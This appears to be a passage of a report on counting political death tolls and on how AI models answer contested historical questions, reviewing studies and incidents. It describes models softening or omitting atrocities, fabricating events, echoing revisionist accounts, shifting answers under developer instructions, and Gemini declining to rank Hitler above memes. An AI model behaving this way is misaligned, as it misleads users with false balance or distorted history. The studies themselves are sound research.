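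The CSIS database also shrank, from 980 incidents since 1994 in the 2021 version to 750 in the 2025 version, despite covering four more years. Its count of left-wing incidents in 2020 fell from 25 to 8. A stricter definition probably explains most of these drops, which show how much an incident count depends on the rules for inclusion.

Grok was still right about which side had killed more people, since every count in this section that compares the two sides ranks them in the same order. Its claim about frequency was also correct for the attacks that CSIS counts, which averaged about 20 right-wing attacks a year between 2011 and 2024 and 4 left-wing attacks a year between 2016 and 2024. A count that included riots and property damage might have supported Musk's objection, but he did not make that argument. Grok's caveat would have been more useful if it had identified this broader definition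 as the one most likely to change the answer.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the New York Times put the same question to Grok under the different sets of instructions that xAI had used that year. Under the May instructions, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". Under the 6 July instructions to be "politically incorrect", it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had also told Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased. No new data explains the reversal, because CSIS didn't publish its report on early 2025 until September, and that report would not have supported such a claim about the whole period since 2016.

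### The symmetry test

A symmetry test means applying one side's counting rule unchanged to the other side to see whether the rule's author still accepts it. The Washington Examiner in effect did this when it asked why Cato had removed one enormous attack and kept another. The easiest way to run the test is to write the rule down without naming any ideology. An author who dislikes the result then has to change the rule for both sides or identify a difference between the cases that would matter just as much if the sides were swapped.

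*When Will Capitalism Answer for Its Crimes?* (2018), from the socialist magazine Jacobin, holds socialism and capitalism to different standards. It dismisses the Khmer Rouge's socialist language as "mere window-dressing" for a movement of ethnic supremacists. It has a point, since the Khmer Rouge did persecute ethnic Vietnamese and Chinese. But it also blames capitalism for deaths from pollution and for the deaths of patients who rationed insulin because they couldn't afford it. It therefore counts a regime's killings against socialism only if the regime practised socialism faithfully, but blames capitalism for any death that a market economy failed to prevent.

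A libertarian could use the first rule to disown the American insulin market because it depends on patents and government licences. Applied to communist governments, the second rule would count every famine they failed to prevent, regardless of intent. Jacobin could defend applying either rule to both sides, but not applying a different rule to each.

The socialist total of 158 million deaths for capitalism uses the highest estimates and a loose standard of blame, in a deliberate attempt to turn the methods of anti-communist writers against them. But it applies that standard unevenly. It assigns all the deaths of the Second World War to capitalism, although the Soviet Union invaded Poland in 1939 alongside Germany, and it assigns only about 7 million war deaths to communism. If a state's participation is enough to make its economic system responsible for a whole war, the Second World War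 belongs in both totals.

In a 2018 essay in *Aeon*, the ethnographer Kristen Ghodsee and the philosopher Scott Sehon accept that communist governments committed horrors, but object to the use of body counts and simple histories to discredit everyone on the left. They ask why billboards reading "100 years, 100 million killed" went up in New York in 2016, and whether the financial crisis or the popularity of the left-wing politicians Bernie Sanders and Jeremy Corbyn had something to do with it. Briarpatch, a Canadian left-wing magazine, notes that this kind of "anti-anti-communism" acknowledges the faults of communist states more often than its 1960s version did.

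Ghodsee and Sehon may be right about the motives, but we can't tell from motives whether a total is right. A campaigner who wants to damage Sanders can still count accurately and use a sound baseline. Their stronger point is that anyone who treats the crimes of communist states as an argument against socialism has to consider what the crimes of capitalist states imply about capitalism.

### India and China

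*Hunger and Public Action* (1989), by the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen, compares mortality in India and China. After independence, India had no famine like China's during the Great Leap Forward, and the book attributes this largely to India's democratic institutions. But in ordinary years India's death rate was much higher than China's, probably because China distributed medical care and other resources more equally.

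They put the difference at close to 4 million deaths a year. That is a gap of about five deaths per thousand people in a country of 780 million, roughly India's population in the mid-1980s. Over eight years it adds up to about 32 million deaths, which is within the range of estimates for the Great Leap famine.

Noam Chomsky used this work to argue that, by the *Black Book*'s own methods, democratic capitalism had caused more than 100 million deaths in India by 1979. Chomsky's total would have to pass three further tests:

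- **The standard of blame.** Most of these people died because the state didn't provide clinics, clean water or enough food, which is a failure to relieve. Courtois's famine deaths mostly followed from policies that took food away. If failures to provide health care count, communism's total has to include them too, such as Soviet deaths in the 1970s that better health care would have prevented.
- **The comparator.** Using China's death rate as the standard assumes that India could have had China's clinics without its famine. If the alternative is China's whole system, the comparison has to include the years when that system starved tens of millions of people.
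- **The adherent.** India held elections and had private businesses, but its governments also ran five-year plans and restricted private industry. In 1976 they added the word "socialist" to the constitution's preamble. A writer who blames capitalism for India's mortality needs a definition of capitalism that includes this economy, and has to use it elsewhere.

Chomsky's figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people capitalism killed. It works better as a criticism of anyone who counts famine deaths under communism regardless of intent but ignores preventable deaths elsewhere because nobody intended them. Drèze and Sen's own comparison is sound because they concluded only that a country can avoid famine and still let millions of people die with little public notice.

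### Subtracting the lives saved

Whether any lives saved by China's health system should be subtracted from Mao's death toll depends on what the total is for. Someone who wants to know whether a system of government lengthened or shortened people's lives needs the net effect, but someone judging a ruler's guilt doesn't. A court, for example, wouldn't acquit a doctor of poisoning one patient because the others recovered.

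An author can leave out benefits without noticing. Ó Gráda pointed out that Frank Dikötter's baseline of 10 deaths per thousand for the Great Leap famine implies that Mao's government had already saved tens of millions of lives. Using that baseline without mentioning this counts deaths above it against the government without crediting the government for having lowered the death rate to that level.

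Benefits need the same causal tests as harms. Death rates fell in most poor countries after the Second World War as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides spread, so another Chinese government would probably have saved many of the same people. Tirthankar Roy credits railways and relief codes with helping to end India's great dryland famines. The lives they saved offset deaths under British rule only if an independent India would not have had them, and Japan built railways without a colonial ruler.

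The same applies to capitalism. Its defenders often credit it with modern medicine and the fall in extreme poverty, and markets probably contributed a great deal to both. But governments paid for sewers, vaccination campaigns and much of the medical research. It is inconsistent to give capitalism all the credit for what went well in mixed economies and blame the state for everything that went wrong in them.

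Political histories can also credit an ideology with a benefit while omitting related harms. The Bulwark's *The Return of Communism Chic* criticises a 2016 New Republic article for crediting communism with helping to defeat Nazism without mentioning Stalin's pact with Hitler. The Soviet contribution to the victory was enormous, but a full account also includes the pact, which was in force for nearly two years.

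A benefit doesn't justify a harm that contributed nothing to it. China didn't need to seize grain from starving villages to vaccinate children. In Kerala, where communists have won and lost office in free elections, death rates fell well below the Indian average without a famine or a one-party state.

Many benefits aren't measured in lives. In a 2009 survey, 72 percent of Hungarians said that most people were economically worse off than under communism. That is relevant to judging the system, though the survey took place during a severe recession. But secure jobs can't be converted into a number of executions, so a writer should report the two separately.

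### Equal rules and unequal blame

The symmetry test can reveal that a writer is inconsistent, but a consistent rule can still be a bad one. Someone could count every death under every government, including deaths from old age, and pass. A rule can also look neutral even though its author chose it for the result it gives. Counting only killings by private attackers makes sense in a study of American terrorism, but in a comparison of ideologies it would leave out everyone Stalin's police shot.

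Applying the same rule to both sides can require a different baseline death rate for each. Sullivan and Hickel's estimate of 165 million excess deaths in British India assumes a normal death rate of about 27 per thousand. At that rate, Dikötter's 45 million famine deaths in China would fall to about 11 million. At Dikötter's rate of 10 per thousand, the 165 million would rise to roughly 360 million. Neither exchange is fair, because China in 1958 had access to medicines that didn't exist in 1900. A fairer rule is to use the death rate that each country could realistically have expected at the time.

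A fair rule doesn't have to produce similar totals either. Under Cato's rules, the right committed 363 murders and the left 68. Adjusting the rules until the totals matched would make the count less accurate, even if it improved a model's score for even-handedness. Equal totals also don't imply equal blame. If one government starved a million people because it wanted them dead, and another let a million starve by refusing to buy grain abroad, the first would be guilty of a worse crime, even though a consistent count would attribute a million deaths to each.

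## How current AI models answer contested historical questions

There appears to be no systematic test of how AI models answer "How many people did communism kill?", and no study of contested history that covers the models released in late 2026. Researchers have tested models on related questions, such as casualties in particular wars, atrocities that governments deny, and disputed causes in economics. Many of these studies used small or old models, so their error rates probably overstate how often the best current models get facts wrong. However, both old and recent models answer differently depending on the language of the question.

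### Death tolls

The closest thing to a direct test is an informal online debate run by Opper, an AI software company. In *Fascism or Communism which one is worth [sic], killed more people?*, six models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5 and Sonar Pro) had to answer the title question with "yes" or "no". Four voted "no", but the models mostly argued that neither answer fits the question. All six leaned towards communism having the higher death toll, though GPT-5.4 put this cautiously.

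Sonar Pro and Grok called it a historical consensus that communism killed more people than fascism, citing Courtois's total of 94 to 100 million deaths under communism and Rummel's of 110 million or more. Sonar Pro described the toll as "direct", although most of those people starved. It also wrote that even the minimum for communism was higher than the toll for fascism, but its own figures were 10 to 148 million for communism and about 25 million for fascism. None of the six closing statements addressed whether the ideologies had caused the deaths.

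In another poll on Opper, Claude Opus 4.7 chose Mao as the worst of several rulers. It gave 30 to 45 million deaths for the Great Leap famine and roughly 6 to 9 million for Stalin, a ratio of about five to one. The first range begins near the top of specialist demographers' estimates, while the second includes almost no allowance for deaths missing from the Soviet archives. Using low estimates for both (18 million and about 9 million) or high estimates for both (45 million and 20 million) would make the ratio about two to one. Mao would still come first, but the answer made the gap look much larger by using high estimates for him and low ones for Stalin. These are single answers to a website's users, so they can't show how often models do this.

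Researchers have tested models' estimates of death tolls more carefully for recent wars. Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), in *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes, and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish strikes on Kurdish areas. On average, the estimates were 27 percent lower, give or take 11 points, in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. Swissinfo adds that answers in the language of the people attacked included more women and children among the dead, while answers in the attacker's language were more likely to deny that a strike had happened.

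GPT-3.5 is long out of date. A current model that searches the web would probably find a reported figure for each strike, but the figures might still differ between Hebrew and Arabic news.

Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026), in *High-Risk Memories?*, also tested old systems. In September 2023 they asked ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions covered how many victims there were, who killed them and who was to blame. Even the best combination of chatbot and language gave accurate answers only about half the time, and Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian were accurate about 30 percent of the time or less. Accuracy was higher for general questions about the Holocaust than for questions about less famous massacres. They asked each chatbot each question only once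 per language, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

In one partial error, ChatGPT said the Germans killed 30,000 to 60,000 Jews at Babyn Yar in September 1941. The established number is around 33,000. The answer's wide range suggested more doubt than the evidence justifies, though a wide range is honest for deaths in the Great Leap famine.

### Softening, omission and requests for one side

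A model can misreport an atrocity even when its numbers are right. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook et al., 2026) tested whether models repeat distortions that governments and political movements promote. Its dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, has a factual account and a revisionist account of each of 500 events from 45 countries and regions. One event is the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, which contaminated nearby villages. Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident.

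A language model turned each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Five small or mid-sized models answered them. A majority vote of three other models decided whether each answer was closer to the factual account. In a second round, the requests pushed for the revisionist version, for instance by asking the model to defend a country against "false accusations".

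| Model | Non-factual answers, neutral request | Non-factual answers, revisionist version requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.6% | 96.9% |

When asked neutrally, the models rarely endorsed the revisionist account outright, doing so in 0.8 to 4.2 percent of their non-factual answers, depending on the model. The most common failure was to soften or leave out the worst facts, such as by calling a state-made famine "agricultural difficulties". This failure accounted for 54.5 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's non-factual answers. Grok 3 mini more often failed by treating the two accounts as equally valid.

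Accuracy also varied with the type of request. Requests for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most non-factual answers, while fact checks and textbook chapters were among the most accurate. A 280-character post leaves little room for detail, and people rarely write commemorative speeches to weigh evidence. Some failures were fabrications. When asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, one model described a dam burst that never happened.

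The figures of 80 to 97 percent mainly show that the models follow instructions. A novelist or a history teacher might want a speech in the voice of a Soviet official, and a model that writes one wouldn't necessarily present its claims as fact elsewhere. Ortu and colleagues didn't ask the same models afterwards what had really happened. Their requests also mixed openly one-sided tasks, such as writing from a patriotic perspective, with demands to expose a supposed truth. It would be more worrying if models agreed with a user who sincerely believed the revisionist version and asked whether it was right, but the results don't separate that from role-playing.

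The neutral rates are uncertain too. No professional historians helped compile the accounts, and most of the sources were in English or from Western scholarship. The rate for GPT-4.1 mini was 8 percent according to one judge and 28 percent according to another. The judges' majority matched the majority of five human raters 86 percent of the time, which is reassuring, but the check covered only 30 answers.

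Ortu and colleagues told the judges to penalise answers for giving fewer casualties than the reference account, but not for giving more. An answer that put the Great Leap famine's death toll at 60 million could therefore pass, while one that put it at 15 million might fail. The rule is sensible for detecting denial, but it means the results can't show whether models exaggerate death tolls.

The dataset also can't show whether models treat communism and colonialism alike, because it has 100 events from China and 76 from Russia and the Soviet Union, but only 3 from India and 2 from the United Kingdom. Documentation may affect the models' answers more than ideology does. For the 50 events from Guinea, 38 percent of answers were non-factual, compared with 11 percent for the 75 from Germany, whose crimes historians have written about far more in English.

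### The language of the question

In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whom 11 AI models credit with 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. They asked in 12 languages and collected nearly 76,000 answers in June 2026. The models are the most recent in this research and include GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

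The models usually acknowledged that credit was disputed, and only 4.6 percent of answers presented one inventor as settled fact without naming a rival. But the names varied with the language of the answer. Alexander Popov, whom Russians honour as the inventor of radio, appeared in 85 percent of answers in Russian and 48 percent of answers in other languages. Bi Sheng, the Chinese pioneer of movable type, appeared 19 percentage points more often in Chinese than in other languages. Famous English-speaking figures such as Newton and the Wright brothers appeared almost every time in every language.

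After adjusting for answer length and other factors, Guey and colleagues estimate that asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of a mention by about 80 percent. That would raise a 50 percent chance of a mention to about 64 percent. Adjusting for the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question barely changed the effect, so it isn't simply due to longer articles about national heroes.

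The wording of the question also mattered, with 11.2 percent of answers leaving out every rival when the question was "Who invented X?" but only 3.1 percent when it named two candidates. "How many people did communism kill?" resembles the first kind of question, since it names only one cause. Mentioning drought or war in the question might produce a fuller answer, though nobody seems to have tested this on famines.

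The study is limited because other models, not people, classified the answers, and nine of the twelve languages are European. It also can't separate the effect of reading a question in Russian from the effect of writing an answer in Russian, because models nearly always replied in the language of the question. The distinction hardly matters to someone using a chatbot, because the two effects occur together and the user sees no warning that asking in another language would have produced a different answer.

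The same pattern extends to political figures, many of whom are blamed for mass deaths. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5, to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. The requests were neutral, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was on a five-point scale.

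Ratings varied with the language of the answer and the region where the model was developed. The contrast was especially clear between Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, and American models answering in English, which were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Each model graded its own text, so some of the gap could come from the grading. A more favourable description of a leader also doesn't necessarily include a lower death toll.

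Chinese models also decline politically sensitive questions about China more often than models from elsewhere, and the gap narrows on less sensitive questions. The obvious explanation is that Chinese law requires companies to restrict political content, although comparing models can't prove that this is the cause. The divide is hard to see on less political subjects. Guey and colleagues found no clear link between where a developer was based and how often its model left out rival inventors. In the tests of revisionism, the French Mistral model did worse than both Chinese ones, but it was also much smaller. The Great Leap Forward is probably closer to the sensitive end, so users in China and the United States may well get different accounts of it.

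These differences could come from the models' training text or from the later stage in which developers shape the models' answers. Bladon (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, attributes geopolitical bias to the later stage and concludes that the language of the prompt amplifies it. If that is right, developers have more control over the bias than they would if it came from billions of web pages.

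### Judging disputed causes

A death toll for an ideology also depends on a judgement about causes, and the largest test of how AI models make such judgements comes from economics. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals about whether one thing raises or lowers another. They selected 1,056 on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. For instance, free-market supporters would expect a minimum wage to reduce hiring, while supporters of intervention would expect it to sustain hiring. They then asked twenty models to predict what each study had found.

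In 878 of these cases, the finding matched what one of the two sides expected. It favoured the intervention side in 507 cases and the market side in 371. Lee and colleagues used them to calculate two measures:

> accuracy gap = accuracy when the finding favours intervention − accuracy when it favours the market
>
> directional bias = 100 × (errors towards intervention − errors towards the market) ÷ all errors

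Suppose a model makes 300 errors, of which 130 lean towards intervention, 100 lean towards the market and 70 match neither side. Its directional bias is 100 × (130 − 100) ÷ 300 = 10.

Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the finding favoured intervention than when it favoured the market. Models available only through their developers' services were right 72.5 percent of the time in the first case and 64.1 percent in the second. The gap was wider, at 14.2 points, for models that anyone can download. Two Claude models were slightly more accurate when the finding favoured the market, Sonnet 4.6 by 0.9 points and Opus 4.6 by 3.3. Harder questions on the market side don't fully explain the pattern, since the average gap only fell from 10.5 to 9.5 points when Lee and colleagues compared questions of similar difficulty.

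The gap is weaker evidence of political bias than it seems. About 58 percent of the findings favoured intervention, so a model that had learned this from the research could reasonably guess "intervention" when unsure and do better on those questions without any political leaning. Directional bias is a better guide, because a model whose guesses matched the real proportions would make roughly as many errors in each direction and score close to zero. The average score was only 2.3 for the closed models and 7.3 for the downloadable ones, which suggests a real but modest lean in many models.

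The accuracy gap also varied by subject. It was 20.2 points in health care and only 1 point in trade, so even within economics a model's lean on one subject is a poor predictor of its lean on another.

Questions about economic findings are only a proxy for questions about historical blame. Each question in this test had a published answer based on data from many people or firms, whereas the Russian Revolution happened only once. The models had to predict only the direction of an effect, but attributing a death toll also requires estimating the effect's size. Opinions about minimum wages have little to do with opinions about Stalin, and a model that overrates the benefits of public health insurance might still describe the Soviet famine accurately. Blame for the famine also depends partly on moral standards, which economic research cannot provide.

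Models can also infer causes where there are none. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models 1,000 lists of patients in which a treatment made no difference. In a typical list, 40 percent of the people who took a pill recovered, and so did 40 percent of those who didn't. The models had to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 0. GPT-4o mini never answered 0 and gave an average rating of 76, while the averages were 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

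The historical version of this mistake is to blame an ideology because many mass killers professed it, without checking how often other governments killed. But the test may exaggerate the problem. Models may avoid the ends of a scale, and Carro and colleagues had no human participants for comparison. They also didn't ask the models to reason step by step, which would probably have helped because the task is largely arithmetic.

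There is very little evidence on how models judge ideology as a motive. One example comes from an art project in Vienna. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer, 2025) describes how ChatGPT narrated a role-playing game about the 1936 murder of the philosopher Moritz Schlick by a former student, and stressed the influence of right-wing ideology on the killer. Grok 3, asked to check that account, called the motives "personal and psychological, not directly political". The two models had different tasks, so this isn't a fair comparison of their politics, but it shows that a user could get opposite answers about whether to count a death in an ideology's total.

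### When models agree with each other

Someone who gets the same answer from several chatbots may take that as confirmation. *Cultural Biases of Large Language Models and Humans in Historical Interpretation* (Celli and Spathoulas, 2025) compared agreement among three models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) with agreement among three Italian students with no expertise in history. Each model and student classified 106 short descriptions of decades, in places such as ancient Rome and modern China, by phase of a historical cycle.

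The models agreed with one another more than the students did when choosing among five phases. They scored 0.33 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among three or more raters, and the students scored 0.09. When choosing among three phases, a different group of students agreed slightly more than the models, at 0.25 against 0.23. All these scores are low, so the study doesn't show that models generally reach a consensus about history.

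The study also shows how a test's "correct" answers can depend on a contested judgement. Celli and Spathoulas treated "growth" as the right label for China in the 1960s, because the theory behind the labels emphasises a new culture that brought people together. Every student chose "crisis" or "decline", and so did Gemini, after reading a description that mentioned violence, economic decline and the persecution of millions. Celli and Spathoulas nevertheless call this a Eurocentric bias. GPT-4 and Claude got credit for following the theory, which doesn't show that they judged the decade well.

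Newer models seem to agree with each other much more than people do, at least when picking sentences from a document. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), readers and models each picked 14 sentences from a typical document of 70. Two readers had 4.1 sentences in common on average, and two models had 8.7. Random choices would give 2.8. After correction for chance and sentence position, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed about five times as much as two readers did, even though they come from rival companies. The documents weren't specifically about history, but models trained on much of the same text could easily share a mistaken death toll too.

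## Even-handed answers and false balance

On 25 February 2024 the pollster Nate Silver posted an exchange in which he asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, who had harmed society more, Elon Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler. Gemini replied that it was not possible to say. Its full answer, which appears in BGR's *Social Justice Activism Has Made Google Gemini Into A Laughingstock*, mentioned that critics found Musk's tweets insensitive and that Hitler's actions had led to the deaths of millions of people, then left the decision to "each individual". Other users got similar answers.

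Gemini also gave an undecided answer on whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, "as both have had negative consequences", according to Brussels Signal (2024). But when asked to compare Hitler with Barack Obama, it called the question "inappropriate and misleading". Stratechery lists an equally undecided answer about Hitler and the repeal of net neutrality, the American rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike.

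NDTV's *Gemini AI's Stance On Elon Musk And Hitler Shocks Internet* (2024) reports that Google called the answer about Musk "appalling and inappropriate" and promised an update to remove it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable", according to Hetzner (2024) in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, though his memo was also about Gemini's historically inaccurate images. By Monday, Wall Street Journal reporters could no longer get the Hitler and Stalin answers from the paid version, according to *Google Mired in Controversy Over AI Chatbot Push* (2024). Google had already blamed the image failures on adjustments that made the model overcompensate in some cases and become too cautious in others, and the text answers may have had a similar cause.

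Gemini declined to say whether Musk's memes or Hitler was worse, although its answer contained the fact that settles the question. A comparison is uncertain if new evidence, or a different but reasonable way of counting, could change the result. The death toll of the Great Leap famine is uncertain because better records could change the estimate by millions. No record or counting method could make Musk's memes worse than the Holocaust, so Gemini's refusal to choose didn't reflect uncertainty. It was false balance, which means presenting two claims as equally supported when the evidence favours one.

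### Three ways to answer

Few real questions are as easy as Silver's, so developers need a policy for the harder ones. A model could decline to rank ideologies, give its best single verdict, or give a conditional answer, stating the counting rule and which conclusions hold under every reasonable rule.

Any ranking of ideologies by deaths depends on choices that evidence can't settle, such as whether to count war deaths. A company with millions of users shouldn't make those choices for them, so its model should describe each ideology's record and let users do the ranking.

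Some rankings, however, stay the same whichever rule is chosen, and declining to give those misleads people. When a knowledgeable source won't choose between two things, people usually assume that the two are close. OpenAI (2025) makes a related point in the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, where it calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda". A defender of declining to rank can reply that a model which describes both records in detail hasn't refused to discuss anything. That is a good reply for capitalism and communism, where the order can change with the rule, but not for Hitler and the memes.

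People who ask about a death toll want an answer, and most won't study the methods behind it. A model has read far more on the subject than they have. Doctors and weather forecasters give their best judgement when they are unsure, and a model should do the same by giving a single verdict.

If a model gives a 70 percent probability that communism killed more people than capitalism, that number combines doubt about famine records with doubt about what it means for capitalism to kill someone. Archival research can't reduce the second doubt. A forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain doesn't have this problem, because everyone agrees on what rain is. It is often sensible for the model to answer using the most ordinary meaning of the words, but if it doesn't tell users that it has done so, they will mistake a choice of definition for a historical finding.

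**A conditional answer.** Every comparison of death tolls combines facts with a counting rule, and users can judge a rule for themselves once they can see it. Some comparisons come out the same way whatever the rule, and the model can state those without any conditions:

> "A killed more than B" is robust if T(A, r) > T(B, r) for every reasonable rule r

T(A, r) is the number of deaths attributed to A under rule r. Amartya Sen proposed a similar procedure for economic inequality in the 1970s. He ranks two countries only when several reasonable measures agree on which is more unequal, and otherwise leaves the pair unranked.

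Deciding which rules are "reasonable" still requires the developer's judgement, which the conditional answer was supposed to avoid. The symmetry test removes rules that their own proponents wouldn't apply to both sides, but it leaves plenty of bad ones. However, the developer is now judging rules, which users can see and argue with. Conditional answers can also create false balance by giving an obscure rule as much space as the one most historians use. They can be too long to read as well, although two or three conditions are usually enough.

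AI systems should not make a value judgement conditional on the user's values when nearly everyone shares the value in question. A comment on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong forum post, recommends that models separate factual claims from value judgements and make the value judgements conditional on what the user cares about, but suggests an exception for values that everyone shares. Without this exception, a model would say that Hitler was worse than a meme only if the user disapproves of genocide.

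### Four test questions

| Question | Declining to rank | Single verdict | Conditional answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's memes or Hitler? | Suggests the two are comparable | Hitler | Hitler, with no conditions |
| Did fascism or communism kill more? | Omits that Nazism killed faster | Communism | Depends on whether famine and war deaths count, but Nazism killed faster |
| Did capitalism or communism kill more? | Omits that the usual count has a clear answer | Communism | Communism on the usual count, with exceptions |
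| Did the Holocaust happen? | Suggests doubt where there is none | Yes | Yes, with no conditions |

Whether communism or fascism killed more people depends on which deaths are counted. An AI system that gave a single verdict would probably rely on Stéphane Courtois's totals of 94 million for communism and 25 million for Nazism. But the lowest published totals for communism, which leave out most famine deaths, are below his figure for Nazism. Fascism's total also rises by tens of millions if it includes everyone who died in the wars that fascist states started.

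A model can say without conditions that Nazi Germany killed faster than communist governments did taken together. Even Rudolph Rummel's figure of 148 million deaths under communism averages about 1.9 million a year over eighty years, against 2.1 million a year for Nazism on Courtois's figures. A much stricter count gives the same ranking, since the Holocaust alone killed about 500,000 people a year over the twelve years of Nazi rule, while 20 million deaths under communism over eighty years is 250,000 a year. Whether that makes Nazism worse is a further question, and a user who asks about total deaths still needs an answer about totals.

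A model trained to present several perspectives may wrongly include Holocaust denial among them. German documents, population statistics, physical remains and the testimony of both survivors and perpetrators all show that the Nazis murdered the Jews of Europe. Historians' estimates of the number killed run from about 5.1 million to a little over 6 million. Even the lowest estimate is in the millions, so the range doesn't support deniers who cite it as a reason to doubt that the murders happened. Estimates of deaths in the Great Leap famine vary much more, but they are also all far above zero, so their range is no reason to doubt that the famine killed people.

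### A model answer

A good short answer to "Did communism kill more people than capitalism?" might read:

> Yes, on the count most people have in mind. Since 1917, communist governments have killed more people through executions, forced labor in camps and famines caused by their policies than capitalist governments have. This count includes deaths in colonies but leaves out fascist states. The communist total is probably between 30 million and 95 million, mostly from famine, above all in China between 1958 and 1962. Other ways of counting could change the answer. Starting earlier would add the slave trade and more colonial famines, which killed many millions. Treating fascist states as capitalist, because they kept private property, could bring the totals close together. Counting everyone who died because they were poor or had no doctor would raise both totals enormously, and nobody has a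 reliable figure for either. All these totals are for deaths under governments, and historians disagree about how far communist or capitalist ideas caused them.

The answer begins with "yes" because many users will read only the first sentence, which should give them a fair impression. It refers to "the count most people have in mind" because "kill" ordinarily implies an action, so few people would say that a government killed a patient whom better hospitals could have saved.

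The lower figure of 30 million comes from conservative estimates: 18 million for the Great Leap famine, which is the lowest specialist estimate, 5.5 million for the Soviet famine of 1932–33, 3.3 million deaths in Soviet police and camp records, and 2 million in Cambodia. These add up to 28.8 million, and executions and camps in China take the total past 30 million. The upper figure is Courtois's total, rounded. The answer leaves out the familiar 100 million, but if a user mentions it, the AI should explain where it came from.

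Starting in 1917 favours capitalism because it excludes King Leopold's Congo and the Indian famines of the late nineteenth century. The date is defensible, since no communist state existed before then, but someone could just as reasonably want capitalism's whole history, so the answer includes a note on what an earlier date would add. Leaving out fascist states also favours capitalism, and the note covers that too. The Nazi total of 25 million is close enough to 30 million that adding it, along with the people killed by Japan's wartime government, could reverse the order if the low estimates for communism are right.

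The last paragraph distinguishes regimes from ideas. It is short because a user who asked about numbers may not want a long discussion of Marx, and can ask for more. The answer omits vaccination and economic growth because the user didn't ask whether either system did more good than harm.

A conservative might think the second paragraph makes excuses for communism, and a socialist might think the "yes" assumes the capitalist side's definition. The conservative's objection is weak, because the paragraph lists rules that real writers use and doesn't endorse them. The socialist's objection is stronger, because putting one definition first gives it an advantage. But some definition has to come first, and the ordinary meaning of the word is the least arbitrary choice. A simple check is to reverse the question. A model asked whether capitalism killed more people than communism should begin with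 "no" and then give the same figures and exceptions.

### What developers ask of their models

Gemini's answer about Hitler would break both OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to answer factual questions from the evidence and to avoid taking a stance on moral ones, except on fundamental violations of human rights such as genocide and slavery. If no valid opposing view exists, the models should answer plainly and without "false neutrality". If there are several significant views, they should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

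However, what people accept can conflict with the evidence. American politicians widely accept that communism killed at least 100 million people, but the evidence for treating that figure as a minimum is poor. When giving a death toll, a model should rely on the evidence and mention the popular figure only to explain it.

Two of OpenAI's examples concern mass killing. In one, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. OpenAI's approved answer first notes that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths, then makes the argument, starting with industrialisation. OpenAI classes a refusal as a violation. In the other, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. The approved answer describes the 1989 massacre. OpenAI rejects a refusal, and also rejects a reply about the square's monuments and cultural heritage, which would be accurate but leave out the massacre.

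In August 2026, OpenAI revised the Spec to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The question "How many people did communism kill?" assumes that an ideology caused the deaths. That premise is debatable rather than false, so a model should give the numbers and add a sentence about the premise, without lecturing the user.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) asks Claude to be accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. It also asks Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

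It is sensible for a model to offer multiple perspectives only where consensus is lacking, but it should check for consensus separately on the deaths, the causes, the role of the ideology and what belongs in the total. Historians broadly agree that tens of millions of people died in the Great Leap famine and that government policy was a major cause, but they disagree about how much of the blame belongs to Marxism. A model that applied the condition to the question as a whole might treat the famine itself as disputed.

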